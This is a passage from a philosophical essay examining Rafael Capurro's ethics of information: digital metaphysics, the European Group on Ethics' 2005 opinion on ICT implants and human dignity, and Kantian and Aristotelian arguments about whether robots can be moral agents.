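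Capurro's word "Socratic" suggests a better reading, in which holding on to openness would mean letting other people check what one says and giving it up if it fails. In his history, the philosopher differs from the inspired poet because the philosopher's ideas have to survive criticism, and Capurro refers to Karl Popper on falsification when he discusses changes of paradigm. The chemist allows such checks when she publishes her method, but the seller does not, however humbly he talks. Someone who honestly submits a mistaken theory to every check also passes, as she should, since she is wrong but not a charlatan. So the test can identify bad faith, but people still need the chemist to find out whether the pill works.

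Heidegger is a hard case for Capurro's test. He became rector of the University of Freiburg under the Nazi regime, and Chernilo writes that the university Heidegger described in his inaugural address of May 1933 answers only to the Führer. By Capurro's test, that is the speech of a charlatan. Yet Heidegger had published *Being and Time* six years earlier, and Capurro takes much of his account of openness from it. It therefore seems better to apply the test to particular messages than to whole persons. The case also shows that a philosopher can describe openness at length without practising it.

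### A friendship as a log of messages

Capurro applies the same distinction to the digital age. He and the Australian philosopher Michael Eldred use "digital ontology" for the view that people today understand things mainly as what can be digitised. Like any other way of understanding things, this one leaves some of them out. Capurro uses "digital metaphysics" for the belief that things *are* only what they appear to be from this perspective.

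The philosopher of information Luciano Floridi used "digital ontology" differently, for the thesis that reality is ultimately digital, which he rejected as uncritical. In *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, Capurro (2008) agrees that the thesis is uncritical but says that it is really digital metaphysics. He then makes the same charge against Floridi's own theory that the ultimate nature of reality is structural. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it shows that Capurro objects to any claim to have found what everything ultimately is, whether or not the claim involves computers.

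A friendship can illustrate the difference. Two women have written to each other for ten years, and their phones hold a log of 40,000 timestamped messages. One of them can learn from the log that she nearly always writes first, or that they have hardly been in touch since March. She is then taking the friendship as data, and what she learns may be true and even painful. But if she concludes that the friendship *is* the log, she will count an afternoon they spent in silence at a hospital bedside as a gap in the friendship, because they sent no messages.

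Capurro and Pingel (2002), in *Ethical Issues of Online Communication Research*, discuss a real problem of this kind. Internet researchers study people's online existence, but those people also exist as bodies elsewhere, and the ethical dilemmas of the research come from this tension. For example, a researcher who treats a message only as text may quote it and harm the person who typed it.

Capurro's distinction is of limited use because it is about what people believe. A company that ranks its customers' friends by the number of messages can teach customers to neglect friends who seldom write, even if nobody at the company thinks friendship is a number. To object to that, Capurro needs an ethics as well as a theory of understanding.

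### Hospitality and care

Capurro sketches this ethics in the essay's conclusion. He describes the present world as a "message society", joined by digital networks and by institutions such as the United Nations, yet divided by wars and at war with nature. He proposes an ethics of "openness and situatedness" instead of universalism, one that "is not about universal laws, but about messages of hope". He reinterprets the autonomy of the subject as the ability to pass on the message of finitude, which he identifies with Buddhist compassion. Hospitality means making room for other ways of being human and for other beings to show themselves. Care means looking after a shared world without trying to flee or master it, and without relying on utilitarian calculation.

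A person deciding about a particular enhancement will want more than hope. Wearing raises a related difficulty about Heidegger, whose work contains strikingly few specific moral prescriptions. Heidegger insisted that he did not advocate the inhuman, but Wearing points out that a philosopher can avoid advocating it and still leave people poorly equipped to resist it. He argues that the *Letter* leaves them poorly equipped because it treats evil as a symptom of the history of being and shifts responsibility away from the people who commit it. Wearing holds that an account of morality must at least leave us with the concepts we need to respond to inhumanity.

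Capurro is in a better position than Heidegger, because hospitality and care are recognisably moral ideas and people can fail to show them. Suppose an employer offers bereaved staff a drug that ends grief within a week, so that they can return to work. Someone guided by care would ask what the grief is for, who else shares it and who gains from ending it. She would probably refuse on the employees' behalf, since the employer is treating a relation to the dead as lost labour. But she might give the drug to a father who, three years after a death, still cannot look after his surviving children. She reaches both decisions without relying on a rule about grief or enhancement, by looking at the world around each patient, which Capurro accuses transhumanists of neglecting.

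This is the best answer the essay allows, and it works for single cases in which people broadly agree about what care requires. It helps less when they disagree. The employer may sincerely believe that he is sparing his staff pain, and some of them may ask for the drug. To settle the matter, we would have to say whether their consent is free and whether it should be decisive, which requires general principles of the kind Capurro wants to move away from. He does not abandon such principles altogether. He writes that universalism can be "transformed", and he states a universal duty himself when he speaks of the respect we owe to all living beings.

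A regulator must decide about the drug before meeting any patients, and needs a rule that also covers people with no one to care for them. Capurro knew this kind of work from the European ethics group, whose opinions dealt with whole classes of technology.

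## Implants and robots

Capurro and the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà were rapporteurs for one of these opinions, *Ethical Aspects of ICT Implants in the Human Body* (Opinion 20), which the European Group on Ethics adopted on 16 March 2005. Twelve members signed it, so it is not a statement of Capurro's own philosophy.

ICT stands for information and communication technology. The implants that concerned the group included pacemakers, electrodes that reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants, which bypass the damaged part of the ear and stimulate the auditory nerve. They also included the VeriChip, an identification chip the size of a grain of rice that guests of a beach club in Spain and the Netherlands could use to pay for drinks.

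### Rules for implants

The group accepts a medical implant if it serves an important purpose, such as saving a life or restoring health, if it is necessary for that purpose, and if no other method is less invasive and more cost-effective. It is warier of non-medical implants, which it calls a potential threat to human dignity and democratic society. It always requires informed consent but does not always consider consent sufficient. For example, it considers an implant unlawful if its only use is to make it easier to enter public premises.

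They would allow implants for enhancement only to bring children or adults into the "normal" range for the population, if the person wishes it and consents, or to improve health prospects, for instance by making the immune system resistant to HIV. Access should depend on need, not wealth, so that implants do not create a two-class society.

The group would ban four uses altogether:

- implants as a basis for "cyber-racism"
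- implants that change identity, memory, self-perception or the perception of others
- implants that enhance someone's capabilities in order to dominate others
- implants as a means of coercing people who do not use them

In *Ethics and Robotics*, Capurro (2009) imagines a case close to the last of these, in which unemployed people would have to accept implants to get certain jobs.

The two permitted purposes rest on different standards. An implant that made people resistant to HIV would take them beyond the normal range, since most people are not resistant. By the same rule, the group would have to allow an implant that kept people healthy until 150. Its real limit on enhancement is therefore health more than normality.

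The ban on changing memory also depends on a distinction between repair and enhancement, which the members admit "is not strict". They describe research on an artificial hippocampus, a brain chip that might restore memory after a stroke or improve healthy memory. Suppose a man of seventy has forgotten as much as most people his age. The chip would enhance his memory relative to other seventy-year-olds but repair it relative to the whole population. In a footnote, the members concede that "normal" is not a precise concept and explain it as the generally prevailing condition, free of malfunction, disease and deficiency. But people already need a standard of normality to recognise a deficiency.

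The group's example of this problem is the cochlear implant for deaf children, which they write "challenges the view that there is a general standard for human capabilities". They complain that the drive to promote these implants neglects the deaf community, especially those who sign, and favours one view of "normality". Yet they only call for further study, and later in the same text they make the normal range a permitted goal. The example fits Capurro's later essay better than it fits this rule, because a deaf child who signs has a language and a world she shares with others, and a doctor who sees only a missing sense overlooks both.

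In March 2026, China approved the first implant of its kind for routine use. The coin-sized device reads brain signals and lets people with spinal cord injuries move a hand with a robotic glove (Dhawan, *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance*, 2026). The United States had no such implant on sale by September, according to NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026). Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes U.S. state bills on brain data that generally require consent, which the European group thought necessary but not sufficient.

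### Two definitions of dignity

The group bases its rules on human dignity and quotes a definition by the medical ethicist William Cheshire. He calls dignity an exalted moral status that every being of human origin has. It is "intrinsic to human substance" and does not depend on abilities that vary in degree. The members present this as one attempt among several, but they also call it the "essential context" for principles such as privacy and informed consent. Elsewhere they write of changes that affect the "anthropological essence of individuals".

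Capurro's later essay would count this as metaphysics, because it bases human worth on a fixed substance. But the members also write in the Opinion that "our very nature depends on the possibility of transforming ourselves", and they call the human body permanently unfinished. The two ideas are compatible only if some human substance stays the same through every transformation. The group does not commit itself to that, and it lists as an open question whether someone whose brain parts have been replaced by implants is still a human being. By Cheshire's definition, that person would keep their dignity either way, because they are of human origin.

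In "Beyond Humanisms", Capurro relies instead on Beyleveld and Brownsword's definition of dignity as an attitude towards finitude and vulnerability. He also cites the group's 2009 opinion on synthetic biology for this definition, so he did not have to break with the group to use it.

Cheshire's definition better protects a man in a permanent coma, who has the status it describes but cannot cultivate any attitude. On Beyleveld and Brownsword's definition, his dignity has to lie in how nurses and relatives treat him, and if they treat him badly, it is harder to say what they have got wrong about *him*. However, Cheshire's definition gives little guidance about enhancement, because an implant cannot take away a status that no loss of ability can reduce. Beyleveld and Brownsword can at least distinguish a patient who wants a pacemaker from a customer who hopes never to be vulnerable again. But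 a regulator cannot license implants according to the customer's attitude, which may be why a legal text and a philosophical essay use different definitions.

A third idea in the Opinion is that dignity "concerns the human self as an embodied self". Capurro develops this idea in his work on robots.

### The body as data

The group objects to viewing human beings as parts of a digital system of natural and artificial messages. On this view, they write, "the human body can be seen as data", and people who hold it either ignore the psyche and language or notice only what can be digitised. The vocabulary of messages is typical of Capurro, and the objection resembles his later criticism of digital metaphysics, but he may not have drafted the passage.

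The Opinion draws legal consequences from this complaint. The group regards the body as both physical and electronic, and it extends habeas corpus, the protection of the body against arbitrary power, to "habeas data". It holds that people with implants may decide who sees the data and need not tell anyone about the device. The group does not favour surveillance by implant, but it says that if legislators permit it, they must specify its uses by law, and an independent court must approve and monitor each case.

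Suppose a woman's pacemaker reports her heart rhythm to a hospital. The doctors treat her body as data, and this may save her life. Her insurer then buys the data and raises her premium whenever her pulse races, without asking why. The group's rule would protect her whatever the insurer believes about the nature of bodies.

### Aristotle's tools and Kant's bar

In *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents* (2012), first given as a talk in Brussels in 2009, Capurro turns from implants to artificial beings that act on their own. He argues that most theories of artificial agents are superficial because they ignore older philosophy.

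Capurro begins with Aristotle's distinction between making (*poiesis*) and acting (*praxis*). A weaver makes cloth, which is separate from her. When she decides how to treat a friend, she is acting, and what she does becomes part of her life and character. Acting well takes *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to judge what is good for a life as a whole. Tools can only make things. Aristotle counts slaves as living tools and says masters would not need them if shuttles could weave by themselves. In Capurro's reading, even a self-moving shuttle could not act in the full sense, because its form comes from the designer's mind and it has no goal of its own.

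The comparison with slaves is also a warning that something people own and use as a tool may not be only a tool. Aristotle called slaves tools because of what their owners did with them, but slaves had lives and goals of their own.

Capurro draws a stricter argument from Kant, using his division between a natural and a free self to separate intelligence from morality. Natural beings can reason, so an artificial being might reason too. But moral agency requires freedom, and for Kant nothing is free insofar as it is part of nature. Whatever people build, out of silicon or living cells, is part of nature. Capurro concludes that, on Kant's premises, it is a contradiction for finite beings like us to create a being that is an end in itself.

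This argument would also rule out children as moral beings, because parents produce them by a natural process. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant grants that we cannot conceive how a physical process could produce a free being, yet he regards every child as a person. He also denies that we can have theoretical knowledge of the free self, so nobody could establish that a machine lacks one. His premises show at most that we could never *know* we had built a moral being.

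Capurro can report what follows from Kant, as he does in "Beyond Humanisms" with the phrase "from a Kantian perspective", but he cannot adopt the conclusion as his own because he rejects Kant's metaphysics. He also writes in the 2012 paper that artificial agents "weaken" the division between the free and the natural, which would weaken any bar that depends on that division.

Other Kantians rely less on this division. In a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker argue that moral agents must make the moral law binding on themselves. They think a robot cannot do this because its rules come from what Kant calls "an alien hand", whether engineers program them or the robot learns them. But children also learn their morals from other people, so whether something is a moral agent must depend on whether it can make a rule its own,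 and not on where the rule came from.

Capurro (2019), in *Ethical Issues of Humanoid-Human Interaction*, comes close to this position. He distinguishes a "what-agent", which follows rules, from a "who-agent", who can criticise the rules she lives by. This distinction restates the bar without Kant's two worlds, but it also makes the bar depend on a capacity. Whether something has that capacity has to be investigated, and nobody can rule out in advance that a manufactured being will have it.

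### Mimicry

In the 2012 paper, Capurro calls a moral code programmed into a robot "a mimicry of morality". A robot in a nursing home may follow a rule never to leave a patient on the floor, but it does not assess whether the rule is good. Capurro (2015) writes in *Living with Online Robots* that robots are supposed to follow moral rules, not to "problematize" them.

To support this, he wrote that nothing in the robotics of his time could compare even with living beings much simpler than humans, and that a robot's decisions ultimately depended on its programmers. These remarks are out of date. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, points out that AI systems no longer need to follow pre-programmed instructions and can solve problems that differ from those in their training. They can also act in ways their makers cannot predict or control.

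The conceptual claim does not depend on those remarks. Striano counts AI systems as agents because they behave purposefully and correct themselves based on results, and explicitly distinguishes this from will and intention. Capurro could accept this, since discovering a better way to win a game does not involve asking whether the game is worth playing.

However, a language model can now write a competent criticism of its own instructions. If questioning rules means producing such a text, some machines already pass Capurro's test. He would presumably call this mimicry too, but then he needs to explain what questioning a rule requires beyond the behaviour. The 2012 paper suggests that an agent's beliefs, needs and desires depend on what it is made of. The language model seems to have nothing at stake comparable to what a nurse has, who may lose sleep or her job over questioning a rule and will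 one day be a patient herself.

Capurro and Striano also differ about responsibility. Capurro thinks people may depend on a humanoid robot only if a person takes responsibility for what it does to them. The robot should make decisions only within a set context and with their prior consent. Striano replies in effect that designers cannot answer for results they could neither foresee nor control, any more than his teachers can answer for his article. He still wants everyone involved to share responsibility and plan for failure. The two positions can be combined, because people can accept liability in advance. A dog owner pays for a bite she did not foresee, and a hospital could likewise agree to pay for unforeseen harm its robots cause.

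### Is it cynical to discuss duties to machines?

Capurro is impatient with the idea that we might one day have duties to artificial agents. In the 2012 paper he writes that it is "cynical to speculate, and to spend public funds" on creating such agents while some six billion human beings do not receive the same concern. He made a milder version of this charge in a 2007 talk, later printed as "Ethics and Robotics". There he calls robots "masks of human desire" and says that they let us moralise about ourselves while drawing our attention away from human rights violations.

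This argument about priorities might justify refusing a research grant, but it does not show that duties to machines are impossible. Discussing such duties does not have to mean neglecting human beings either. In Kim and Schönecker's volume, Benossi and Bernecker doubt that robots will ever be moral agents but still ask whether we should want them to be. Such robots might make better nurses for highly infectious patients. They would also have rights, so people could no longer use them for all the dull, dirty and dangerous work. Engineers and governments need to think about this before they build the machines, including when they decide how to spend public money.

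The same chapter explains Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes us more tolerant of human suffering. If that is right, we might also owe it to one another not to torment a robot that whimpers convincingly, even if it feels nothing.

Capurro does not follow his own advice. In the 2015 talk he remarks that, according to Buddhist ethics, "we should not build robots capable of suffering". Anyone who takes that seriously grants that a suffering machine would matter morally. His charge is fair against a company that sponsors conferences on robot rights while mistreating its warehouse staff, but not against people who ask about robot rights to avoid creating new victims.

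### Embodiment as a weaker ground

Capurro bases respect on embodiment rather than on a human substance or Kant's free self. He explains embodiment through two German words for the body. *Körper* is the body as a physical object, such as a surgeon sees on a scan. *Leib* is the body as someone lives it in a world she shares with others. It includes the street she used to cross without thinking and the journey she still hopes to make. It is also opaque to her, because illness can confine her to the here and now whatever her plans.

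Capurro calls embodiment a "weaker" but perhaps more plausible foundation for care and respect than Aristotle's or Kant's. It is weaker because it requires fewer beliefs. People can see that they live in bodies that can fail them without accepting an immaterial intellect or a self outside nature. This foundation also avoids the Opinion's difficulties with substance and normality, since a woman with a brain implant and a deaf child without an implant both still live in a shared world.

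But this foundation does not preserve Kant's bar. An organism designed in a laboratory might have needs and fall ill, and Capurro expressly extends respect to non-human agents. He also admits that embodiment is hard to translate into clear limits on what people may own or patent. He leaves the question of which artificial organisms people may patent to ethical and legal judgement, so a patent office would still have to decide.

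Capurro welcomes artificial agents as an "antidote" to the ambitions of Aristotle's and Kant's theories, because these agents blur the boundaries on which both theories relied. But he warns that the technology can itself degenerate into a "techno-metaphysics, such as so-called transhumanisms". Someone who no longer believes in the soul may come to believe that a person is really a program, and so replace one fixed essence with another.
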